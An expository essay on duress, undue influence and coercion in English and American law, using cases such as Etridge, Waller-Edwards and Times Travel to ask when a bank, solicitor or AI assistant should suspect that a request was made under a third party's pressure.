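# Duress, Undue Influence and Coercion as Tests for Whether to Honor a Person's Request

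## The problem of a request made under someone else's pressure

Lawyers in England, the United States and other common-law countries use the terms duress, undue influence and coercion for pressure that undermines a person's agreement. Duress is pressure by an illegitimate threat. Undue influence is broader and includes the abuse of a position of trust or dominance, even without a threat. Judges developed both ideas to decide whether a contract, a gift or a will should stand. Banks, solicitors and doctors face the problem earlier, when they suspect that a partner, a relative or an employer has pressured someone into making a request.

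A woman asks her bank to move all her savings into an account that only her partner controls. She passes the security checks, and when the clerk asks whether she is sure, she says this is what she wants. That may be true. The couple may be buying a house, or she may trust him with money more than she trusts herself. But he may instead have threatened her that morning in case she refused, and the clerk would hear the same answer.

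The second possibility is plausible. Ipsos UK surveyed women for the charity Surviving Economic Abuse, and Wilson-Garwood's *Counting the Cost* (2025) presents the results. According to the charity's summary, *Economic abuse at "national emergency" levels*, an abuser had controlled the money or economic resources of 15% of women in the UK, more than four million, within the previous twelve months. Of these women, 42% had told nobody. Wiper, Barros Pena and Royal, who study how banks might prevent such abuse, report that 1.2 million women had a current or former partner restrict their access to their own bank account in a year. These figures count women, not transfers, so they don't show how many requests like this one result from coercion.

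### Three parties

The woman is the requester, the person who makes the request, gives the consent or signs the document. The bank is the recipient, which must decide whether to act on the request. Her partner is the pressurer, the person suspected of pressuring her, whether or not he did anything wrong.

In a two-party dispute, the person who applied the pressure is also the one trying to enforce the bargain, and few people would object if a court took the benefit away from him. When someone else applied the pressure, the person who receives the request may have done nothing wrong and known nothing about it. *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2025, shows how this makes it harder to decide whether to enforce the bargain. In late 2011 Catherine Waller-Edwards, then emotionally vulnerable, began a relationship with a builder named Nicholas Bishop. She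 owned a home worth about £600,000 with no mortgage and had £150,000 in savings. He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was still building, which already secured one of his debts. In 2013 the couple remortgaged that house. The bank understood that the loan would clear the existing mortgage, help the couple buy a home and pay off £39,500 that Bishop owed on his car and credit card. It did not know that £142,000 would go to his former wife as a divorce payment. The couple separated and fell into arrears, and in 2021 the bank went to court for possession of the house.

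The trial judge found that Waller-Edwards had entered into all of these transactions under Bishop's undue influence, and nobody challenged that finding. The dispute was about the bank, which won in three courts before losing in the Supreme Court.

Proving improper pressure is enough to defeat a claim by the person who applied it, but more is needed against anyone else. Lord Hobhouse set out the steps in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. The wife must first prove that her husband's undue influence affected the transaction. If she cannot, she is liable. If she can, the court considers whether the lender was "on inquiry", meaning that it knew enough for the law to require precautions before it relied on her consent, and then whether it took reasonable steps.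 Under the older rule, as Lord Nicholls noted in the same case, a wife escaped liability only if the lender had been privy to the misconduct. *Duress and Undue Influence*, Martin's introduction for law students, describes an American rule close to the modern English one. The victim can undo the contract unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the pressure, and gave value or materially relied on the deal.

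Whether the recipient of the request "gave value" matters here. A lender has paid out money and could lose its security, so fairness to the lender matters too. A bank that only carries out a transfer has much less at stake, as does an assistant that drafts the instruction. Rules about which of two innocent parties should bear a loss give the bank or the assistant limited guidance. Their advantage is that the money has not yet moved.

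### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A clerk with doubts about the savings request could be worrying about any of these:

- Did she say it?
- Did she have the capacity to decide it?
- Was her choice free of wrongful pressure?
- Is it wise?

Security checks verify who made a request. They may catch a man who has taken his partner's phone or forged her signature, but if he pressures her into typing the instruction herself while he watches, she will pass the checks because she knows her own password.

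Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a decision. Under section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, every adult in England and Wales is assumed to have it. *From Best Interests to Better Interests?* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, sets out the two things that anyone challenging this assumption must show. The person must be unable to understand, retain or use the relevant information, or unable to communicate a choice, and the cause must be an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. A woman who is frightened of her partner but otherwise well has no such impairment, so she has capacity under the Act.

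A customer under pressure may even give in because her reasoning works. The textbook chapter *Duress*, from the CAUL OER Collective, quotes the Australian judge McHugh J, who observed that a person under duress "knows only too well what he is doing" and submits because the alternative looks worse. When the problem is abuse of trust, she may not sense any pressure at all, but Lord Nicholls made a parallel point in *Etridge* that someone can fully understand a large gift and still be acting under another person's influence. Asking the customer to explain the transaction back in her own words, a common precaution, therefore checks whether she understands it but gives little evidence of whether she is acting freely.

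According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Inherent Jurisdiction Note* (2016), Munby J held in SA, a 2005 English case, that the High Court could protect adults with mental capacity if they were, or reasonably appeared to be, under constraint, subject to coercion or undue influence, or for some other reason unable to choose freely. He relied on the court's inherent jurisdiction, the powers it holds without a statute. The Mental Capacity Act then made it unclear whether those powers survived.

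The Court of Appeal addressed this doubt in *DL v A Local Authority*, which concerned a man in his fifties who lived with his parents, aged 90 and 85. *Vulnerable adults still protected by High Court's "great safety net"* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2012) reports that the courts worked from assumed facts, many of which he contested. The argument against intervention was that a court has no right to interfere when a capable adult chooses to live in a risky or exploitative situation. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others*, the local authority replied that this would abandon people who were overborne by undue influence but not covered by the Act. The Court of Appeal agreed. According to the Law Gazette's case report, *High Court*, it described the power to intervene as aimed partly at "enhancing or liberating the autonomy" of the vulnerable adult, a reason that a believer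 in self-determination can accept.

*Interpersonal influences on decision-making capacity*, a study of court judgments, points out that this power reaches only people who have capacity under the Act, so a judge must settle the question of capacity before using it. In practice, the line between incapacity and undue influence blurs. Craigie (2021), in *Conceptualising 'Undue Influence' in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, distinguishes six models of undue influence across different areas of law and policy. One of them, drawn from cases on medical consent, treats an overborne will as a kind of mental incapacity. Denzil Lush, a retired senior judge of the Court of Protection, which handles the affairs of people who lack capacity, wrote in *Repetition of a disturbing theme* that capacity is often fairly simple to establish while undue influence is "notoriously difficult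 to prove", which leaves thousands of people with mild cognitive impairments easy to exploit. Because capacity is easier to check, any recipient of a request may be tempted to check it and treat the result as an answer about pressure.

Whether the transfer is wise is a separate question. Under the Act, an unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity. During the parliamentary debates, Lord Brennan proposed an exception for "wholly irrational" decisions, but the proposal failed. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls applied the same principle to guarantees given by wives, saying that a wife may enter a financially foolish transaction for her own reasons. One criticism of the High Court's protective power is that it lets judges consider whether a decision is wise. Landmark Chambers' *Decision making, mental capacity and undue influence* argues that judges were wrong to start intervening in vulnerable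 people's unwise decisions without proof of any legal wrong.

A bad bargain is still evidence, because courts may infer undue influence partly from a transaction that calls for explanation, such as a woman giving away everything she has and getting nothing back. The evidence also builds up over time. Lord Christopher complained in the same debates that focusing on single decisions hid the effect of a series of them. Waller-Edwards, for example, lost her house and savings in several steps, and the bank saw one of them.

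### Void, voidable, and where the rules come from

Neither side can enforce a void contract, while a voidable contract binds until the wronged person chooses to have it set aside. If she does, the court will usually try to put both parties back where they would have been without it. Martin's example of a void contract is a husband who threatens his wife with a kitchen knife, grabs her hand and forces her to sign a loan. If he had only threatened her, the loan would have been voidable, because a person who submits to a threat has still consented, however poor that consent is. A loan he obtained by undue influence would also be voidable.

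The difference between void and voidable transactions matters most once the property is resold. Williston, in *Confusion Between Void And Voidable Transactions*, part of a treatise on American contract law, used the sale of a horse as an example. If the original sale was voidable, a later buyer who pays for the horse in good faith keeps it. A seller who acted under threats could have reclaimed the horse from the man who threatened her, but she cannot reclaim it from that later buyer. A victim who delays undoing a transaction therefore risks losing the property, and one who still lives with the person pressuring her may delay for years.

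Voidability also lets the requester decide whether her request stands. A recipient who treats every suspect request as void makes that decision for her. A fair objection is that she cannot decide freely until the pressure stops.

These rules come from the common law, equity and statute. Judges built up the common law case by case in the ordinary courts, and its doctrine of duress originally covered little more than physical violence. Equity developed in the separate Court of Chancery as a corrective based on conscience, and its doctrine of undue influence covered subtler means of persuasion. An Act of 1873 merged the courts into a single High Court in which equity was to prevail in a conflict, though the legal historian Michael Lobban notes that scholars still dispute whether the two bodies of law merged as well. The modern English test of capacity comes from statute, which is law enacted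 by Parliament. This history explains why duress and undue influence overlap so much, and why neither corresponds neatly to capacity.

### Judging afterwards and deciding beforehand

A court examines a transaction after it has happened. The Waller-Edwards remortgage completed in October 2013, and by the time the Supreme Court gave judgment in June 2025, a trial judge had heard the evidence and made detailed findings. Both sides can call witnesses and cross-examine the other's. A party's failure to respond can also be informative. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), children had charged their inheritance to pay their indebted father's mortgages. The circumstances pointed to undue influence, the father did not appear to answer, and the children won.

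The clerk has the woman's message and perhaps a few minutes to consider it. The clerk can infer nothing from the partner's silence, since nobody has accused him of anything. Lord Nicholls thought it neither desirable nor practicable for banks to find out for themselves whether a husband was exerting undue influence. A bank cannot discover what happens between a couple at home, and he expected that many wives, if not most, would be "understandably outraged" by the questions a proper investigation would need.

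The House of Lords therefore set the level of suspicion that triggers a lender's precautions much lower than the level of proof a court needs, and it kept those precautions modest. They are meant to reduce the risk of a wrong, not to establish whether one has happened. In *Waller-Edwards*, Lady Simler added that a court must view the transaction as it looked to the bank at the time. A recipient will hardly ever act if it waits for the proof a court needs, but it will wrong many honest couples if it treats its own suspicion as proof.

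### Whose wish an assistant defers to

An AI assistant that receives the savings request is in the clerk's position, often with less information. Suppose its designers have given it two aims, to protect the user's options and to defer to what she says she wants. It might measure her options using empowerment, which counts the distinguishable futures a person can bring about by her own actions. The two aims usually agree, but here they conflict because the transfer she has asked for would leave her with fewer options.

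If the assistant simply deferred to her, her partner could control it by making her say the words. An assistant that simply protected her options would also block generous gifts and ordinary mortgages. A free gift and a coerced transfer of the same sum reduce her savings equally and differ in how she came to ask, so counting the options she has left cannot settle whether to honor her request.

Craigie describes a similar conflict in her work on people with mental disabilities who have help making decisions. On one view, the helper should carry out whatever wishes the person expresses; on the other, the helper should carry out decisions that are the person's own, which may sometimes require challenging the person. Craigie recognizes that the second view could bring back paternalism under a new name. But she also observes that if someone asks a friend for help with a personal loan, the friend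 would do a poor job by only supplying the facts, noting the answer and carrying it out. An assistant that follows the second view needs some way to tell whether a request expresses the person's own wish or someone else's. English judges have been working on that problem since at least 1807, when Lord Eldon framed the issue as "how the intention was produced".

The recipient of a request first decides whether anything about it calls for precautions. If so, the recipient looks for threats, and then for subtler abuse of trust or dependence. Wills and medical treatment need their own versions of these tests, because the maker of a will is dead by the time anyone disputes it, and a patient who refuses treatment may die. Even clear coercion doesn't settle whether to comply, because refusing the request can expose a frightened person to worse harm. The recipient can also delay, talk to the person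 privately, report the matter to someone else, or arrange a way to undo the act later. How hard to press at each step depends on the base rate, which is the share of such requests that are coerced, and on how much a mistake would harm the person making the request.

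## When to become suspicious: the rule for banks and guarantors

An English bank must take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, promising to pay them if he doesn't, even if she shows no sign of fear. The rule covers guarantees, so it wouldn't apply to a transfer of savings to a partner's account, where a bank has other options, such as holding the payment. It is still probably the fullest answer English judges have given on when the recipient of a request should start to worry that a third party is pressuring the person making it.

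### From O'Brien to Etridge

The rule began with *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993). The legal scholar Belinda Fehlberg sets out the facts in *Stand by Your Man?* (1995). Barclays agreed to a larger overdraft for a company in which Mr O'Brien, but not his wife, had an interest. In return, he guaranteed the company's debts and the couple gave the bank a charge over their home, which let it take the house if the debt went unpaid. The clerk ignored the bank's instructions to make sure both spouses understood the documents. Mrs O'Brien signed without reading them. Her husband had misled her into believing that the charge covered only £60,000 and would last a few weeks.

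The House of Lords ruled for her. Lord Browne-Wilkinson gave two reasons why a bank in this position is put on inquiry. The deal does not appear to benefit her financially, and deals of this kind carry a substantial risk that the husband has wronged her to get her signature.

Lower courts then disagreed about what a bank had to know. The Court of Appeal thought the bank must at least know that the couple lived together, or that this particular wife trusted her husband with her finances. In *Etridge* the House of Lords rejected that reading. Lord Nicholls treated the two factors as the reason for the rule, not as facts to prove each time. A bank is put on inquiry whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts. The same rule applies when a husband guarantees his wife's debts, and to unmarried couples of either sex if the bank knows of the relationship. It also applies when a wife guarantees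 the debts of a company in which she and her husband hold the shares, even if she is a director.

He then went beyond couples because of a case about an employee. Helen Burch was a junior worker in a company owned by a Mr Pelosi, and she had no shares in it and no seat on its board. She gave the bank an unlimited guarantee of the company's overdraft and a second charge over her flat. When the company went into liquidation, the bank demanded £60,000 from her, according to a summary of *Credit Lyonnais Bank Nederland NV v Burch* (1996), but it lost the case. The Independent's *Mortgage set aside for undue influence*, a law report of the appeal, records the court's view that trust between an employee and her employer could raise a presumption of undue influence.

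The judges in *Burch* relied on facts from which the bank could have inferred that she trusted Pelosi. Lord Nicholls wanted a simpler test. A nephew may dominate an elderly aunt, or a secretary her employer, and he saw no sensible way to limit the rule to particular kinds of relationship. He concluded that lenders should take precautions whenever the relationship between guarantor and debtor is non-commercial. His examples of commercial guarantees were a guarantor who is paid a fee and a company that guarantees another company in its group. Burch was an employee whom nobody was paying for the risk, so her guarantee fits neither example. Other countries have adopted different rules. In *Garcia v National Australia Bank Limited* (1998), the High Court of Australia declined to follow *O'Brien* and kept to its own 1939 precedent on wives' guarantees.

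Lord Nicholls still wrote that wives often give such guarantees for good reasons, since the family may live off the husband's business, and he presumed that wronged wives were a small minority. A court will infer undue influence only from a transaction that calls for explanation, and he thought an ordinary guarantee by a wife usually doesn't. A bank may therefore have to take precautions over a guarantee that is no evidence against the husband.

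The case for such a low threshold is mostly practical. A bank can see that a father is putting his daughter forward as guarantor, but it has no good way to measure how much she trusts him. Lord Hobhouse acknowledged that the risk of undue influence ranges from very small to nearly probable, and that a higher threshold would have spared the low-risk families and allowed a stronger response to the rest. He accepted the low one because bank officials could apply it without exercising judgment. He added that a bank may not ignore signs of greater danger. A loan to postpone the collapse of a failing business should concern it more than one backed by a viable plan, and a bank is as well placed as anyone to tell them apart.

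### What the bank and the solicitor must do

In *O'Brien*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected someone from the bank to meet the wife privately, warn her of the risk and urge her to take legal advice. Banks sent wives to solicitors instead, because they feared that customers would later base a defence on what a manager had supposedly said at such a meeting. Lord Nicholls accepted this arrangement in *Etridge* but set conditions for future transactions.

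The bank must first contact the wife directly. It tells her that it will require written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, and explains that this is meant to prevent her from disputing, once she has signed, that the documents bind her. It asks her to name the solicitor, and it must not proceed until she herself has replied.

A wife may name the solicitor who already acts for her husband, even though the scheme depends on independent advice. Lord Nicholls recognized that she may hold back in front of her husband's solicitor, and that the solicitor may put her interests second without noticing. He still allowed it because a separate solicitor often adds significantly to the cost, some wives would rather see someone they know, and a solicitor who takes a wife on has the same duties to her as to any other client.

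Next the bank sends the solicitor the financial facts, which usually include the purpose, amount and terms of the new loan, what the husband already owes, his current overdraft limit and a copy of any written application. The information is confidential, so the bank needs the husband's consent. If he refuses, the transaction stops. Lord Hobhouse thought a refusal would itself be a clear sign that something may be wrong.

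The solicitor then meets the wife face to face, without her husband, and explains the matter in plain language. Lord Nicholls set a "core minimum" for the advice:

1. What the documents are and what they could do to her. She could lose her home, and she could go bankrupt.
2. How serious the risk is. This includes the amount of her liability, the bank's power to increase or change the loan without asking her, her own means, and whether the couple have anything else to repay it with.
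3. That she has a choice, and that the decision is hers alone.
4. Whether she wants to go ahead. She may prefer the solicitor to negotiate first, for example for a lower limit on what she could owe.

If the wife authorizes it, and only then, the solicitor confirms to the bank in writing that he has explained the documents and their practical implications. If the bank believes or suspects that her husband has misled her, or that she is not acting freely, it must tell her solicitor the facts behind its concern. This is the only step that depends on the particular couple.

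The law treats a bank that skips these steps as if it had known of any undue influence or misrepresentation the wife can later prove. A bank that follows them usually keeps its claim on the house even if the solicitor advised her badly, unless it knew or should have realized that she hadn't been properly advised. She can still sue the solicitor.

### Why nobody has to investigate

Nothing in this procedure requires anyone to ask the wife whether her husband threatened her. Lord Nicholls ruled out such questions for both banks and solicitors, in the banks' case partly because so many wives would resent them. The Court of Appeal had taken the view that a solicitor must satisfy himself that his client was free from improper influence, and refuse to act for her if he couldn't. Lord Nicholls replied that solicitors aren't equipped for this and usually lack the materials. He said the inquiry would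 be "intrusive, inconclusive and expensive", and that the husband who needed the loan would bear the cost.

His argument depends on how many couples the precautions cover. Every couple in this position has to go through them, including the many with nothing to hide, so an inquiry that might be reasonable in a few worrying cases is hard to justify as routine. The House of Lords could have required a more searching inquiry in fewer cases, but it chose limited precautions for every such couple.

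It also refused to give the solicitor a veto. Lord Nicholls relied on a 1911 judgment in which Fletcher Moulton LJ said that independent advice does not mean independent approval. A solicitor who thinks the guarantee is a bad idea should tell the wife so, give reasons, and leave the decision to her. But if it is "glaringly obvious" that she is being "grievously wronged", the solicitor should decline to act further.

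That is a very high standard, and it is unclear what happens after the solicitor stops acting. *Commerce over care* (Rowan, 2025), which is based on interviews with solicitors, points out that Lord Nicholls never said whether the solicitor should tell the bank why he stopped. The husband can then take his wife to a less careful solicitor. The Court of Appeal's rejected version would have helped, since it required the solicitor to tell the bank that he had advised her and had declined to continue. Rowan also notes that the professional code in force at the time of her interviews set a lower standard than *Etridge*. A solicitor with reasonable grounds to suspect duress or undue influence was expected to satisfy himself that the instructions represented the client's wishes.

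### One-tenth of a loan

Courts treat joint loans differently from guarantees. In *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*, which the House of Lords decided alongside *O'Brien*, a husband pressed his reluctant wife to borrow £150,000 with him against their home. The application said the money was for a holiday home and for paying off the existing mortgage, but he used most of it to speculate in shares. The trial judge found actual undue influence, yet Mrs Pitt lost, because what appeared to be a loan to both of them for a shared purpose gave the bank no reason for concern. Fehlberg thought her position at least as bad as Mrs O'Brien's, because her husband's pressure left her no control over whether the paperwork made her a guarantor or a joint borrower.

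Many loans are partly for joint purposes and partly for one person's debts, which was the problem in *Waller-Edwards*. Catherine Waller-Edwards had a pension of £7,000 a year, according to Ann Stanyer in the Law Gazette. She and Nicholas Bishop remortgaged for £384,000, and the bank knew that £39,500 of this, about a tenth, would clear his own debts.

The Court of Appeal looked at the loan as a whole and asked, as a matter of fact and degree, whether it was for his purposes or their joint purposes. The bank won because nine-tenths of the loan seemed to be for both of them. The UK Supreme Court rejected this test. Lady Simler held that a lender is put on inquiry if more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan goes, on its face, to pay one borrower's own debts. Waller-Edwards won because £39,500 was not trivial and the bank had not taken the *Etridge* steps.

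Lady Simler's main reason was that the joint part of a loan does not make the other part safer. A woman who takes on her partner's £39,500 debt for nothing in return is exposed to the same risk of pressure whether or not the couple also borrow to buy a flat. Lady Simler also thought that a lender cannot judge degrees of risk case by case, but can see from the application whether one borrower is taking on the other's debt. The law firm Linklaters, in *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol*, expected the decision to increase the burden on retail banks, which must now scrutinize such loans at the outset. The decision surely does affect more loans, but scrutinizing each one should be easier than under the Court of Appeal's test, because the bank only has to weigh up whether the sum is trivial.

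Lady Simler described the *Etridge* scheme as binary, in that the lender must take all the steps or need take none. This is in tension with Lord Hobhouse's view that more danger calls for more care, although the lender must still pass on any actual suspicion.

A bright-line rule also has a weakness, which *Pitt* had already exposed. The bank is judged on what it can see in the application, so a man who lies on the form can avoid triggering the rule. Bishop's divorce payment was more than three times the size of his car and credit card debts, but it didn't help put the bank on inquiry because the bank didn't know about it. If he had hidden the smaller debts too, Waller-Edwards would probably have lost her case.

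### Does the advice protect her?

Lord Bingham, who agreed with Lord Nicholls in *Etridge*, acknowledged that the precautions should almost eliminate the risk that a husband has misled his wife about the deal, but would only reduce the risk of coercion, to a level at which the lender may properly proceed. He didn't say how low that level was or how anyone could tell whether the risk had fallen that far.

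The two wrongs need different remedies. A competent solicitor would have told Mrs O'Brien within ten minutes that her liability didn't stop at £60,000. But an accurate explanation of the risk may not help a woman who is signing because she fears what will happen at home if she doesn't. Lord Nicholls accepted that outside advice doesn't necessarily free a person from another's influence, and that whether it does is a question of fact in each case.

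Counsel for the wives argued more bluntly that the advice was often perfunctory, that the banks knew it, and that the whole system was a "charade". The appeals contained plenty of examples. Mrs Wallace said she spent three or four minutes in the office of the bank's own solicitor and signed where he told her to. In Mrs Coleman's case, the solicitor's clerk asked her husband whether he had explained the documents to her and, when he said he had, asked for her signature. Lord Nicholls called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. He responded by spelling out what proper advice contains. That is a reasonable reply to the complaint that solicitors were cutting corners, but it doesn't help much with the objection that a frightened woman will still be afraid after good advice.

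Fehlberg's interviews with guarantors for a 1997 book provide evidence on that objection. She had predicted in 1995 that a wife would think less about property than about what refusing would do to her marriage, and so would be less inclined to seek advice or follow it. Rowan reports that some of the guarantors had signed because they felt they had no choice but to do as their husbands instructed, and that two had been visibly upset while signing in front of a solicitor. The interviews show that a solicitor's presence is not enough to make a woman feel able to refuse, but they took place before *Etridge*, so they can't show how women fare under the stricter procedure.

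Rowan's own 2018 interviews show how solicitors applied the new requirements. She contacted 237 solicitors, mostly around Birmingham, and interviewed 22 who had given this kind of advice. Seventeen described working through a checklist supplied by the lender, although Lord Nicholls had said the bank should have no control over the advice. Fifteen said it wasn't their job to judge whether the client should go ahead. Only two had ever advised a client against going ahead, and two asked about the state of her relationship.

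Rowan also gave 12 of the solicitors a scenario in which a client understands the risks and signs, but a colleague then sees her visibly upset as she leaves the building with her husband. Seven said they would most likely send the bank its confirmation without contacting her again. One, the only interviewee who didn't specialize in commercial work, suggested that she might have hay fever. Elsewhere in his interview he had been among the more careful solicitors, asking clients about their means and being willing to tell them that a guarantee was not in their interest.

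Some of this is less damning than it looks. Solicitors who say that the decision belongs to the client are repeating what Lord Nicholls told them, though they leave out that he also expected them to give her reasoned advice if they thought the deal was against her interests. Another interviewee recalled a wife who was keen in front of her husband but, once alone, asked many questions about what could go wrong. Rowan reads this as a warning sign that he should have pursued. It may have been, but a willing wife with sensible worries might do the same, and one reason for excluding the husband is to give her the chance to ask. The sample is small, and nobody interviewed the clients, so the study can't show how many of them were under pressure or changed their minds.

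It does suggest that the procedure is weaker in practice than on paper. The interviews in Rowan's doctoral thesis, *Commerce over Care* (2021), also suggest this. Guarantors typically did not choose their own solicitor, which removes one of the few steps designed to give the wife control. She concluded that *Etridge* had done more to protect lenders than to protect guarantors.

The House of Lords' answer to calls for stronger protection was that small businesses need a source of finance. Lord Nicholls noted that firms with fewer than ten employees made up about 95% of British businesses and provided nearly a third of all jobs, and that second mortgages on the owner's home were a significant source of start-up capital. If banks could not rely on a wife's signature, they would stop lending against jointly owned homes, and families who wanted to take the risk would lose the chance. He thought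 only a complete ban on these guarantees could ensure that no wife signed one under pressure.

Auchmuty (2010), in *Judgment*, disputes this. Her chapter is an opinion in *Etridge*, written as if she had been one of the judges, for a book of feminist alternatives to real decisions. She welcomes Lord Nicholls's new steps but thinks the courts had been too ready to believe the lenders. She writes that banks threaten to restrict credit whenever anyone asks them to take more care, but have never carried out the threat. She compares their complaints with those of conveyancers, who protested about the cost and embarrassment when a 1980 decision forced them to ask about a wife's rights in the home, but then got used to it.

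Neither side offered figures on how lending would respond to a stricter rule, but one document from the *Etridge* appeals supports Auchmuty's position. By December 1988, years before *O'Brien* reached the House of Lords, National Westminster Bank was instructing managers, in an internal action sheet, to insist on independent legal advice where they had any doubts and to make sure that the solicitor was not also acting for the borrower. That last requirement was stricter than the rule Lord Nicholls later adopted to save costs. The instructions don't prove what managers did, but a major bank evidently considered them workable.

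Following the rule also costs more than some of the judges' language implies. The Supreme Court said in *Waller-Edwards* that a lender can comply simply and inexpensively, but the lender mostly writes letters. The couple pay the solicitor, and the Law Society's *Undue influence*, guidance for solicitors on their duties after *Etridge*, estimates that proper advice is likely to take "several chargeable hours". A solicitor who charges for much less time is probably not giving the advice Lord Nicholls described.

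Auchmuty would have allowed three appeals that the House of Lords dismissed, including Mrs Etridge's own. A solicitor had told the bank that he had explained the charge to Mrs Etridge when he hadn't. The trial judge awarded her £2 in damages against the solicitors because, in the judge's view, she would have signed anyway. Auchmuty objects that nobody can know this, since Mrs Etridge never had the choice. If the judge was right, though, full and honest advice would have made no difference to her, which is awkward for the whole scheme.

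Auchmuty also proposes a protection that doesn't depend on the wife's ability to refuse. Many of these guarantees were unlimited, so a wife who signed once could be liable for whatever her husband borrowed later. Auchmuty would stop banks from using unlimited guarantees in such cases, except in exceptional situations. Lord Hobhouse proposed something more limited, saying that a private guarantor's liability should have a stated monetary limit and that any legal adviser should tell her so. A cap would limit what the woman could lose even if she was coerced into signing.

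## Testing for threats: duress

An English bank can take every required precaution over a wife's guarantee without anyone finding out whether her husband threatened her. If she later says he did, a judge deciding whether her agreement stands has to consider whether it's true. The law of duress sets out what she has to prove.

### What the victim must prove

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that the American Law Institute published in 1981. Open Casebook's *Defenses*, a collection of teaching materials, reproduces the *Restatement*'s rules on duress. Under Section 174, agreement compelled by physical force creates no contract. Under Section 175, a contract is voidable if the other party made an improper threat that induced the victim to agree and left her no reasonable alternative. Section 176 lists the threats that are improper.

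English law has much the same elements, which Lord Burrows set out in the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). The victim must show that an illegitimate threat, or other illegitimate pressure, from the other party caused her to enter the contract. If the pressure was economic, such as a threat to break an existing contract, she must also show that she had no reasonable alternative. Lord Burrows noted that this requirement appears not to apply to other kinds of duress. Under the Restatement it applies to every threat, so a woman whose partner threatened to hit her formally has one more thing to prove in the United States than in England.

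Hardship alone is not duress. In April 1942, when food was short in occupied Greece, Eugenia Demotsis borrowed 500,000 drachmas and promised to repay $2,000. She later said the drachmas had been worth $25. In 1949, a Texas court held her to the full sum, with interest. The issue was whether she had received anything of value in return. Duress would also have been hard to argue, because the lender had exploited her hardship but had not caused it.

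The philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave a reason for upholding agreements that people make in desperate circumstances, even though doing so looks harsh. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, quote his example of a cancer patient. Nobody wants to need chemotherapy, but a patient who needs it also needs the power to consent to it. Similarly, a woman who empties her savings because the rent is due is under pressure, but a clerk who refused to help her would only make things worse.

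### Which threats are illegitimate

Under section 176, threats of a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as assault or defamation) are improper. So are threats of criminal prosecution, of a lawsuit in bad faith, or of a breach of the duty of good faith under an existing contract with the victim. Other threats are improper if the resulting exchange is unfair, including a threat to do something that would hurt the victim without significantly benefiting the person making the threat.

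In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a husband has a lawyer, but his wife, who has a history of severe emotional disturbances, doesn't. He tells her that unless she signs a separation agreement that is unfavorable to her, he will accuse her of desertion, keep her belongings and stop her from ever seeing the children. She signs, but she can have the agreement set aside.

Threats to do something lawful are harder to judge. A blackmailer may be free to report a crime to the police, and may even have a duty to, but he does wrong by demanding money for his silence. Lord Burrows argued that a threat of a lawful act can amount to duress, since it would be very odd if such a threat could be criminal blackmail but never duress in a civil case. He said that when the threatened act is lawful, the court should concentrate on whether the demand was justified.

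Times Travel was a travel agency in Birmingham that sold almost nothing but tickets to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airlines, then the only airline with direct flights from the UK. Travel agents were in dispute with the airline over unpaid commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice to end the agency's contract and cut its fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agency out of business. The airline offered a new contract that required the agency to give up its claims to past commission. One of the agency's two directors asked to take a draft away to discuss it with his son and get legal advice. The airline refused, and the agency later signed.

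The airline was legally entitled to do everything it had threatened. The trial judge nevertheless found duress, but the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Burrows found no duress because nobody had proved bad faith. The airline owed the commission that made up the largest claim, but had genuinely believed it didn't. Lord Burrows would have found duress if the airline had known it had no defence and had deliberately made the agency more vulnerable to its demand.

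Lord Hodge, joined by the other three judges, thought that even this would not have been enough. He identified two situations in which English courts had treated lawful threats as duress. In the first, someone exploits his knowledge of a crime. In an 1866 case, a bank's representatives pressed a father to take on debts for which his son had forged the father's signature, and implied that the son might otherwise be prosecuted and transported for life. In the second, someone facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to make the claimant vulnerable and force him to drop it. James Ting, the former chairman of a collapsed company, used forgery and false evidence to obstruct a scheme that would have paid for the company's liquidation, until the liquidators promised not to pursue him.

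Lord Hodge kept the category narrow because English law has neither a general duty of good faith in making contracts nor a rule against unequal bargaining power. A monopolist may demand a very high price, and he saw no principle that would allow this but forbid what the airline did. He also feared a wider rule would make commercial agreements uncertain, and thought Parliament should decide when hard but lawful dealing goes too far. He expected courts in the United States and Canada, where contract law includes a general requirement of good faith, to be more open to claims like the agency's.

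Most of these reasons concern business, and they carry less weight in a dispute between a couple. Lord Hodge welcomed an Australian textbook's suggestion that judges might more readily treat non-commercial threats, such as threats to publish information, as illegitimate. A man who threatens to report his partner's undeclared earnings unless she hands over her savings resembles the bank in the 1866 case more than the airline. The clerk shouldn't dismiss the threat just because the man has a right to report her.

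### How much the threat must matter

People often agree to something for several reasons. *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), a Privy Council appeal from New South Wales, arose from a fight between two businessmen for control of a property company. Armstrong was its chairman and largest shareholder, and Barton was its managing director. In January 1967 Barton agreed to buy Armstrong out. A year later he asked a court to undo the deal because Armstrong had threatened to have him murdered. The trial judge accepted that Armstrong had made threats but found that Barton had signed mainly out of commercial necessity. The New South Wales appeal court said Barton had to prove he would not have signed without the threats.

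The Privy Council ruled for Barton by three votes to two. The threats only had to be one of his reasons for signing, even if he might well have signed without them. Armstrong had to prove that the threats had contributed nothing, and he couldn't. Lord Cross took the rule from the law of fraud. According to a case summary of *Barton v Armstrong*, he reasoned that a man who lies to get a signature can't defend himself by showing that the victim had weightier reasons for signing.

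The same could easily be true of the woman at the bank. She may want to buy a house with her partner and also be afraid of what he will do if she says no. Under *Barton*, he could not uphold the transfer just by showing that she wanted the house. A sensible explanation for the transfer should reassure the clerk somewhat, because it makes it more likely that her partner had no need to threaten her, but it doesn't rule out a threat. But the clerk can't presume that the transfer was coerced. Armstrong had to disprove the effect of his threats only after Barton had established that he made them.

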